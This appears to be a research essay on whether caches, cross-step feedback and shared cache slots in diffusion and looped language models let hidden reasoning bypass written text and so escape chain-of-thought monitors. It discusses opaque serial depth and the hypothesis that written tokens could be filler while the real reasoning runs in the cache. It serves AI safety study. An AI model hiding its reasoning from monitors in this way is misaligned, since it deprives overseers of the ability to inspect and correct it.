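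A chain can still span many steps. Suppose the cache stores position 7's layer-11 key from step 40. At step 43, position 9 attends to that key in layer 11, and the cache stores position 9's resulting layer-12 key. At step 47, position 12 attends to this second key in layer 12. The chain spans eight denoising steps, but its end is only 12 layers from a partial sequence, as it would be in a single pass.

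Each time a chain moves from an old state to a newer one, it also moves up a layer. This limits how long a trace of an early step can last, whereas hidden-state feedback has no such limit. If no cached entry is more than A steps old, a trace that bypasses the text can affect predictions for at most 32 × A steps. One of dLLM-Cache's settings refreshes its cached prompt entries every 50 steps, which puts the limit above 1,500 steps, too high to affect a 256-step run.

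The difference in depth is much larger. Over 256 steps, the longest hidden chain in a cached LLaDA is 32 layers. It could reach 256 × 32 = 8,192 layers if each step fed its last-layer vectors into the first layer of the next, as in the design that Zhong and colleagues trained.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula that converts layers into operations. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a sequence of S positions, the depth is roughly

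L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For LLaDA with 512 positions, this gives 32 × (48 + 9 + 17) = 2,368 operations. Feedback over 256 steps would raise it to 606,208. By the same measure, no open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000. These figures are not comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation. Their method gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490.

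### Refresh decisions as a narrow way back

The proof assumes that the choice of what to recompute does not depend on hidden computation in higher layers. A fixed schedule meets this condition, but some adaptive methods do not. The table shows how much information each method's refresh decision can carry from the top of the network to the bottom of the next pass.

| Method | What decides which states to recompute | Information sent down per step |
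|---|---|---|
| dKV-Cache, Fast-dLLM | step count, decoded positions, block boundaries | none |
| dLLM-Cache | step count, and a value test within each layer | none |
| Elastic-Cache | change in attention, which triggers recomputation in higher layers | none from the refresh test |
| EntropyCache | highest entropy among the newly decoded tokens | 1 bit |
| d2Cache | confidence, and attention combined across all layers | up to 135 bits for masked positions, plus up to 1 bit for every other token |

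Elastic-Cache may pass a little more information from deep layers to earlier ones through its choice of tracked tokens, because attention in deep layers helps determine which tokens the network processes at the next step.

In EntropyCache, Cheong and colleagues use the final probabilities at one step to decide whether the next step is a full pass. This yes-or-no decision affects the next step from its lowest layers up. Opaque serial depth doesn't depend on how much information a path carries, so a path through a single bit counts in full. If the decision is not readable, a literal count gives 8,192 layers for 256 steps, the same as for full hidden-state feedback.

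However, the definition is based on the shallowest circuit, and EntropyCache has a much shallower one. After a full pass, the cache depends only on the partial sequences since then, so if the sequences are known, the only unknown is when the last full pass happened. At step t there are at most t possibilities, and a circuit can compute them all in parallel, each within 32 layers. This gives the refresh decision that would follow in each case, and the circuit can combine these decisions in pairs to find which case is real. For 256 steps, this takes eight rounds of table look-ups, which add roughly a hundred operations to the 2,368 for one pass.

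Such a circuit would compute 32,896 hypothetical steps instead of 256. For GSM8K, that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, far below Sheffield and colleagues' limit of 10²⁶ on circuit size. They reason similarly about Mamba, a type of model that passes a hidden state from token to token. They count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even when it runs one token at a time, because an equivalent parallel calculation exists.

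A circuit that nobody would build may be a poor guide to what a model can do, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest counting only natural circuits when decisions depend on the result. By that standard, logging the refresh decisions and treating them as readable restores the limit of 32 layers. The log takes 32 bytes for 256 steps. In LLaDA with a confidence threshold of 0.9, many of the decisions can already be inferred from the partial sequences. If a step decodes two or more tokens, each of them reached the threshold, so their entropy was too low to trigger a refresh.

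d2Cache sends more information down. At each step, Jiang and colleagues select 32 masked positions and a set of other tokens to recompute, and the number of ways to choose 32 positions out of 256 gives the figure of 135 bits. The real amount must be much smaller, because their score strongly favours masks close to existing text. The parallel circuit for EntropyCache does not work here, since d2Cache has no full passes that would reset the cache after the first one. Someone who logs the selected positions can again apply the 32-layer limit, although a list of positions does not explain why the program selected them.

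The best reason to discount these paths is that a refresh decision only determines whether the next pass uses a stale state or a fresh version of the same state, and the two are usually close. Little information passes through the paths, but that is a weaker reason. Sheffield and colleagues dismiss something similar in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where a repeated normalisation adds about 12,200 operations to the depth. They regard the resulting figure as a flaw in their measure because each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Each refresh decision, however, is followed by a complete pass with all the learned parameters.

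### Caches shared between layers

The induction fails completely if a low layer can read what a higher layer stored. No caching method for LLaDA or Dream described so far allows this, but some looped autoregressive models do. A looped model runs the same group of layers several times before it writes a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model called Huginn on 800 billion tokens.

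A looped model normally needs a separate set of cached keys and values for every loop. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of slots, k, and had loop i read and write slot i mod k. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Without special training for this, Huginn scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, with four slots, compared with 5.63 in its standard form. Sharing works because every loop computes its keys and values with the same matrices, so entries from different loops are compatible. LLaDA's layers each have their own matrices, so a query in layer 1 would not match a key from layer 32 unless the model had been trained for it.

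MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out that sharing cache slots between loops can lengthen the hidden chain. If a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, loop 6 overwrites the slot from loop 1, so loop 1 of the next token attends to a state that has already been through five loops. The longest chain then grows by five loops with every token. After 100 tokens it is 505 loops long, although no token has had more than ten. The written tokens could in principle be filler while the real reasoning happens through the cache.

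Shared slots undermine Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring written reasoning, because they let information get from late layers to early ones without passing through written tokens. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth of a model with shared slots grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas looping with separate slots only multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of loops.

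Sharing saves much memory with little increase in perplexity. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) tested models with up to 32 loops and reduced the cache from 66 sets to four by keeping only the final loop's keys and values. Perplexity rose by at most 0.11% with 16 or 32 loops and by at most 0.85% with five.

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) compares two ways to handle tokens that leave the loop early. One copies a token's last state into the slots for the loops it skipped. Later tokens then read a shallower state in those loops, which adds no depth. The other keeps a single slot per layer and overwrites it in every loop, so a new token in its first loop can attend to an earlier token's state from its last loop. The second method saves more memory, but it creates the recurrence that MBaert describes.

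The question became prominent in September 2026 because of press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might be a looped model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that this could refer to the depth per token, which would not rule out a chain that grows across tokens. On a test of long calculations without written reasoning, MBaert found that Astra could handle three to four times as many steps as OpenAI's next best model. The test does not show what caused this gap, and one commenter on MBaert's post interprets OpenAI's other statements as ruling out recurrence.

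*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. This is right about depth if each loop has its own cache slots, but not if the first loop can read the second loop's entries for earlier tokens.

The same could happen in a looped diffusion model. If its first loop read the keys and values that its last loop had stored at the previous denoising step, the hidden chain would grow with every step, as it does with hidden-state feedback. An engineer could add such a cache purely to save memory.

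### DiffusionGemma's feedback between steps

DiffusionGemma has a path from its last layer to its first by design. It works on a canvas of 256 tokens and passes two things from each denoising step to the next. One is the canvas itself, which people can read. The other is a set of self-conditioning vectors, one per position, which Engels and colleagues define as

Sᵗ = softmax(ℓᵗ / τₜ) W_E

Here ℓᵗ holds the network's scores for every token at step t, and W_E holds the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. The temperature τₜ, which varies between 0.8 and 0.4, controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring tokens. If the network gives "Paris" 60% and "Rome" 40% at some position, the self-conditioning vector there is 0.6 times the vector for "Paris" plus 0.4 times the vector for "Rome". At the next step, a small feed-forward network transforms this mixture and adds it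 to the input at the same position.

A prediction that never appeared on the canvas can therefore go through the whole network again. Engels and colleagues calculated the upper bounds on depth for a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, autoregressive | 21,235 | 1.0× |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1× |
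| DiffusionGemma, states between steps opaque, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6× |

The last two rows imply that each additional step adds 12,435 operations. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so in the opaque case its depth would be about 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

Which row applies depends on whether people can read the self-conditioning vectors. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens in each mixture and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The modified model matched the original on programming, mathematics and science questions when they kept eight tokens per position. It also did so when they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3% (at most 33 per position).

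Engels and colleagues then examined the retained tokens for 800 user prompts. Most were the final token at that position, a final token within ten positions of it, or a word similar to one of these. With the 3% threshold, these categories covered more than 85% of the retained tokens even at the first steps. When eight tokens were kept per position, many fell outside these categories at later steps. By then the network was often almost certain of one token and the other seven were mostly noise, although they could not rule out that those seven carried hidden reasoning.

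This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not depend on a rich hidden code between steps. But the modification did not reduce what passes between steps to plain text, because the model still received the exact probabilities of the retained tokens, which someone reading only the list of words does not see. Engels and colleagues say that the argument is not airtight.

They also tested whether a monitor that reads DiffusionGemma's full response can identify what influenced its answer. In some tests, they added a hint to a question and asked the monitor to detect its effect. The results were similar to those for Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning, which is usually harder to monitor. But DiffusionGemma's responses ran over many canvases, and between canvases it works like an autoregressive model. Nobody has measured how well a monitor does when all the reasoning happens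 within one canvas.

The final text may omit intermediate results that the model used to produce it. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A log of the canvas at each step would include the 3. LLaDA's standard sampler cannot make such a replacement because it never changes a token after decoding it.

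### Redwood's stricter standard

Sheffield and colleagues do not accept successful interpretation as grounds for calling a state readable. They want a measure that developers can calculate before training, from the design of the model and the training plan alone. In their version, a point in the computation interrupts a hidden chain only if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training has taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
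- Its outputs are limited to tokens that got their meaning in this way, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They add that training must not send gradients back through such a point, because doing so could turn its tokens into a private code. The standard is strict about architecture, but ordinary later training does not disqualify such a point, even if it garbles the written reasoning.

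LLaDA and Dream meet the conditions because each denoising step takes in and outputs only tokens and masks. DiffusionGemma does not, because it passes mixtures of token vectors between steps, and a mixture is not a token. Its full 48-step chain therefore counts as opaque, even if Engels and colleagues can read something from the mixtures. Sheffield and colleagues value that work but doubt that such methods can replace readable reasoning, and they expect the methods to become less effective as models grow. Models that add noise to numerical representations of text also fail to meet the conditions.

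They have more reservations about LLaDA and Dream than this verdict suggests. They suspect that diffusion models reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because the whole text develops at once and the intermediate states can look garbled. They consider an alternative rule, under which only a small number of bits at a time can interrupt a hidden chain. A diffusion model that writes many tokens in parallel would then count as deep even without a cache. They note that caching complicates this rule, because one pass could compute and store thousands of extra bits, and later passes could release them a few at a time with almost no further computation. To prevent this, they suggest limiting the total number of bits written to a fixed fraction of the operations used.

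With an approximate cache, LLaDA passes stored activations as well as tokens from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues count stored activations as opaque memory, and they warn that a model can build up a very long chain of computation by repeatedly reading such memory, processing it and writing it back. Same-layer caches don't allow this, because each round of reading and writing moves up a layer and the chain ends after 32 layers. On a fixed refresh schedule, LLaDA's depth therefore stays at that of one pass, even if the cache counts as opaque memory.

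However, opaque serial depth does not measure how much information moves through hidden states. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls it an incomplete proxy for this kind of communication. Under the proposal, AI companies would separately disclose whether their models store memories as activations and whether agents receive parts of each other's key-value caches.

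## Do models make use of the old states?

LLaDA and Dream were trained without stale states, yet their scores often barely change when a cache supplies them. A model could "make use" of old states in three senses. It reads them if changing them changes its output. It tolerates them if its answers stay about as good as with fresh states. It gains from them if it does better because they provide something that a full pass over the current text would not. Only a gain would show that caching gives the model a useful memory outside the text.

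### Reading and tolerating

Attention sums over cached and new positions alike, so old states affect the output unless their weights are close to zero. Ma and colleagues' results confirm this: performance collapsed when they cached tokens without a one-step delay, whereas a model that ignored cached entries would have scored the same with and without it. But without the delay, the cache lacked the written tokens themselves, so the collapse does not show that the model needs anything beyond the text.

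Near-equal accuracy with caching is evidence that models tolerate old states. Li and colleagues put the accuracy loss from Fast-dLLM's DualCache below 1%, which is a little too low given LLaDA's larger losses on GSM8K with long answers. The simplest explanation for the small losses is that most old states are close to the new ones. A model can depend heavily on an old vector and still give the same answer if the new vector would have been almost identical.

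Experiments by Rulli and colleagues suggest a second reason. They shifted LLaDA-1.5's activations towards the average for an earlier or later stage of denoising. After a shift at layer 6, later layers removed most of the difference, except when the target stage was extreme. A shift at layer 29 did change the predictions, making the model more confident when the target stage was later and less confident when it was earlier.

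They did not test caches, but the outdated progress signal in cached states could lower confidence in the same way. This might help explain why LLaDA needed more steps with DualCache under the threshold rule. The network can correct such errors only at positions it recomputes, because stored states bypass the layers that would correct them.

### The HumanEval result

With dKV-Cache-Decode, LLaDA's HumanEval score rose from 39.63% to 46.34%, or from 65 to 76 of 164 problems. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

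√[(0.396 × 0.604 + 0.463 × 0.537) / 164] ≈ 0.055

The gain of 0.067 is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time.

Both runs used the same problems, however, so a paired comparison would be better. It depends on how many problems changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If 11 changed to right and none to wrong, the gain would be very unlikely to be chance, but if 40 changed to right and 29 to wrong, the same gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. The gain exceeds two standard errors if no more than about 30 problems changed, but that number can't be calculated from the two totals.

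HumanEval also stands out because it had the largest change of six benchmarks. If caching had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would still show a gain of 1.2 standard errors or more about half the time.

Ma and colleagues suggest that caching helps with long outputs because these models underuse their context. They cite LLaDA's GSM8K score with 512-token answers, which rose from 80.97% to 83.13%, or about 1.4 standard errors under the same independence assumption. But LLaDA's MBPP score did not change, although those answers were also 512 tokens long. On Dream, with one token per step, dKV-Cache-Decode lowered HumanEval from 57.93% to 57.32% and MBPP from 55.8% to 53.4%. The PD variant raised Dream's HumanEval score to 59.76% but lowered MBPP to 51.0%.

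Other caches have moved HumanEval scores in both directions.

### Chance, distraction or memory

LLaDA's standard confidence sampler uses no randomness, so repeating a run would give the same score. A gain could still reflect chance, because a small disturbance can change which token ranks first and therefore whether a program passes its tests. One could measure this effect by adding random errors, as large as the drift, to freshly computed keys and values. If repeated runs with these errors varied by ten problems, a gain of 11 would need no further explanation.

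Another possibility is that caching reduces distraction from masked positions. Once a decoded token's keys and values are frozen, changing predictions at those positions no longer affect them. Rulli and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Piskorz and colleagues that the number of masks strongly affects these models' performance. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues describe distant masks as mainly biasing the length of the answer, so freezing them should lose little content.

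The problem with this explanation is that a stale state was computed when even more positions were masked. Caching keeps the masks' influence constant but does not remove it. A better test would recompute every state at each step and block decoded tokens from attending to masks. If the HumanEval score rose just as much, memory would not be needed to explain the gain.

If useful memory were the cause, it would have to work over short intervals, because dKV-Cache-Decode refreshed LLaDA's cache every eight steps. Less frequent refreshing should then also help, at least up to a point. In experiments that varied the refresh rate, such as those with Elastic-Cache and LLaDA-V, it mostly hurt. Old states may still have helped slightly on some problems, but any such benefit was smaller than the harm from staleness.

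### Computation at masked positions

Old states at masked positions could help if the network computes something useful there. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) tested whether predictions that the sampler discards help the network predict the token that the sampler keeps. They call the positions of these discarded predictions latent tokens.

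One experiment compared two versions of small diffusion models trained on puzzles. In the standard version, every position could attend to every other. In the restricted version, a masked position could attend to itself and the decoded tokens, but not to other masks. Accuracy on Sudoku was 80.2% for the standard version and 68.1% for the restricted one. On Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to assign attributes to people from a list of clues, accuracy was 96.9% for the standard version and 71.5% for the restricted one. The restricted version processed about half as many tokens.

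A third design can run with different numbers of latent tokens without retraining. More latent tokens usually improved accuracy, though a model trained on partly filled Sudoku boards benefited little. On web text, adding latent tokens reduced perplexity from about 48 to 40, still above the 36.48 of a standard diffusion model.

He and colleagues also trained autoregressive models with additional masked positions on 36 × 36 Sudoku boards. Adding more of these positions led to better boards when the models were trained to predict the tokens at those positions, but to worse boards when they were trained to predict only the next token, even though the amount of computation was the same.

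These results are evidence against the distraction explanation, at least for small models on puzzles, because attention between masked positions helped. They also show that masked positions can hold useful intermediate results, which DualCache would carry into later steps. But all the benefit He and colleagues measured arose within a single step. A fresh pass repeats this computation with more of the answer visible, so the old states would help only if they held something the new ones had lost.

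### Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement

Zhong and colleagues trained LLaDA to use old states directly. Their method, Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, saves the final-layer vectors from one denoising step and lets the first layer of the next step attend to them. With normalisation left out, the added calculation is:

M = Hᴸ from the previous step

C = Attention(A W_Q, M W_K, M W_V) W_O

Ã = A + αC

Here A holds the first layer's vectors after its ordinary attention, the W matrices belong to the new module, and α sets the strength of the old information. The feed-forward sublayer then receives Ã instead of A. The module increases the number of parameters by 0.82% and the running time by 3.8%.

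One reason for choosing this source was that final states are highly similar at consecutive steps. This similarity means the old vectors are in a familiar form, but also that the model will recompute much of what they contain anyway.

During training, the network runs two consecutive denoising steps and learns from its errors at both. The method treats M as a fixed input, so errors at the second step do not directly train the first step to put useful information in M. Zhong and colleagues used S1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning, to train the new module and small adapters added to the original weights.

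The instruction-tuned LLaDA's score on GSM8K rose from 78.62% to 83.47% with 256-token answers. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 23.44% to 38.28% with 128-token answers. But the baseline in this comparison was not trained on S1K. A separate control received ordinary fine-tuning on S1K for the same number of steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 256-token answers. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems.

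| Model and benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned with old states |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, Countdown | 11.72 | 14.84 | 21.88 |
| LLaDA base, GSM8K | 64.75 | 71.34 | 79.23 |
| LLaDA base, SVAMP | 80.33 | 82.33 | 82.67 |
| LLaDA instruct, Countdown | 21.48 | 25.39 | 29.30 |
| LLaDA instruct, GSM8K | 78.62 | 83.24 | 83.47 |
| LLaDA instruct, SVAMP | 86.67 | 88.67 | 89.00 |

The instruction-tuned model gained 4.85 points on GSM8K, but fine-tuning alone accounts for 4.62 of them. The remaining 0.23 points amount to three problems out of 1,319. For the base model, the version using old states beat the fine-tuned control by 7.89 points, far more than chance would explain. On Countdown, the extra gain is about two standard errors for the base model and one for the instruction-tuned model. These estimates assume 256 test problems, a number consistent with the reported percentages.

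The control may also have had less computation. Training with old states uses two passes per step, so a control trained for the same number of steps may have had fewer passes.

The larger Countdown gain, from 23.44% to 38.28% with 128-token answers, has no fine-tuned control. When Zhong and colleagues froze LLaDA's original weights and trained only the new module, the score was 23.05%, slightly below the baseline. The old-state path therefore could not produce this gain without changes to the rest of the network. Training only the module worked better in other cases. For example, it raised the base model's score on the same test from 6.25% to 16.02%.

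With a key-value cache, the trained models' Countdown gain at 128 tokens was 5.08 points, compared with 14.84 without the cache. This result also lacks a fine-tuned control. The trained model has still not been tested with M replaced by zeros or by final states from another problem. That test would show how much the network depends on the old states themselves.

### A separate memory

In *MetaState*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to this test. They froze LLaDA and Dream and added a memory of 64 slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. After every denoising step, one module reads the final-layer vectors and another sets how much of each slot to overwrite. A third adds information from the memory to the network's inputs at the next step.

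Training backpropagated through four denoising steps, so the modules could learn what to store and how to read it. All tests also used Fast-dLLM's DualCache and threshold rule. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned models. In the last row, the memory is reset to zero at every step.

| | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
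| Original | 78.5 | 37.2 | 74.8 | 56.1 |
| With memory | 79.5 | 39.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 |
| Memory set to zero | 62.6 | 23.8 | 77.6 | 61.0 |

Removing the memory lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 16.9 points, so the added modules depended on it. But this drop greatly overstates the memory's benefit, because the score with memory was only one point above the original model's. Without the memory, the modules seem to have disrupted a network that worked well before they were added. Dream kept most of its GSM8K gain without the memory, so the gain came mainly from the new modules and their training.

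Activations at consecutive steps were about equally similar in both models (0.974 for Dream and 0.977 for LLaDA), so this similarity did not predict how much a model depended on information from earlier steps.

To test what the memory contained, Xia and colleagues also trained a simple probe to rank candidate numbers by how likely they were to be correct intermediate results in a GSM8K problem. The score was the average of one divided by the correct number's rank, so 1 is perfect. For numbers not yet visible in LLaDA's answer, the probe scored 0.588, compared with 0.363 for the best control that did not read the memory. The memory thus held intermediate results before they appeared as text. This does not show that the memory was their only source, because the frozen network might have been able to recompute them from the visible text.

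Earlier steps do seem to contain information worth preserving. On a subset of GSM8K, LLaDA's final answer was correct for 63% of problems, but at least one of its complete intermediate predictions was correct for 79%. Adding the memory raised final accuracy to 66% and left the 79% unchanged. Part of the gap may be luck, since a problem counted toward the 79% even if only one of many intermediate predictions was correct.

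### Carrying states over many steps

The best evidence that a diffusion model can benefit from accumulated old states comes from Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*. Their models add the final vector from the previous step to the input at the same position:

input = token vector + normalised final vector from the previous step

In training, the network runs twice on the same partly masked text. The first pass supplies the old vectors, and the network learns to use them in the second.

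Jo and colleagues trained models on web text and measured how natural the generated text was by its perplexity under GPT-2 Large, an older language model (lower is better). With 1,024 denoising steps, carrying the vectors forward reduced perplexity from 108.94 to 49.13. Training the ordinary model for twice as many steps, to roughly match the computation, reduced it only to 108.22. Carrying the vectors forward also made the text slightly less varied, but not enough for repetition to be an obvious explanation for the lower perplexity.

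To test whether the benefit accumulated, they periodically replaced the old vectors with ones computed from the current text. Text quality improved as the interval between these resets grew. This comes close to isolating the third claim, because the resets removed the computation accumulated over earlier steps but left the weights and the form of the vectors unchanged.

The benefit also depended on having enough steps. Carrying vectors forward raised perplexity from 198.72 to 248.02 with 32 steps, but already lowered it from 145.48 to 122.34 with 64.

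The method also helped with arithmetic. In models with 85 million parameters, success on four-number Countdown rose from 86.5% to 94.4%. On Game of 24, the same puzzle with a fixed target of 24, it rose from 47% to 63%. Jo and colleagues did not report the reset test for these puzzles, so the evidence that old states help over many steps is limited to text quality, in models much smaller than LLaDA.

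DiffusionGemma also passes information between steps by design. All these models are trained to use a path from late layers to early ones. An approximate cache gives old states to a network without that training, and only at the layer that produced them.

### Training with a cache in the loop

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to use its cache without anyone intending it. The model generates answers, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. If both generation and the weight updates used stale states, training could favour weights that store useful intermediate results in those states. It could equally favour weights that make the model less sensitive to stale states.

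If the cache were used for generation but not for training, training would update a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers. *KV4-RL* (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch in Qwen3-8B-Base, an autoregressive model, though the errors there came from rounding the cache rather than from reusing old states. Generating the training answers with a 4-bit cache removed the improvement that normally came late in training, even with a standard statistical correction for the mismatch. An 8-bit cache did little harm. Keeping selected positions at 8 bits and the rest at 4 gave a final Math500 score of 87.68%, compared with 88.16% for an uncompressed cache.

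*G-KV* (2025) shows that a model can adapt to an altered cache. Its method deletes less important entries from an autoregressive model's cache to save memory. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with the reduced cache for 400 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, it did better in most settings than a model trained with the full cache. The paper also used distillation to train a model with the reduced cache to imitate one with the full cache. In both cases, the model learned to cope with missing entries rather than to use old ones.

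Reinforcement learning can train a diffusion model without stale states. *ReflectDrive-2* (2026) uses it to train a model that plans a car's path. The description of the road scene cannot attend to the path that the model is generating, so the description's cached keys and values are exact.

A diffusion language model trained by reinforcement learning with dKV-Cache or d2Cache would be a better test of the third claim than the original LLaDA or Dream. Researchers could measure its score both with cached states and with a full pass at every step. If the cache helped, they could replace it with one from a run that reached the same partial sequence by filling in the tokens in a different order. A drop in accuracy after the swap would suggest that the model was using information about its earlier steps that the current text did not contain.
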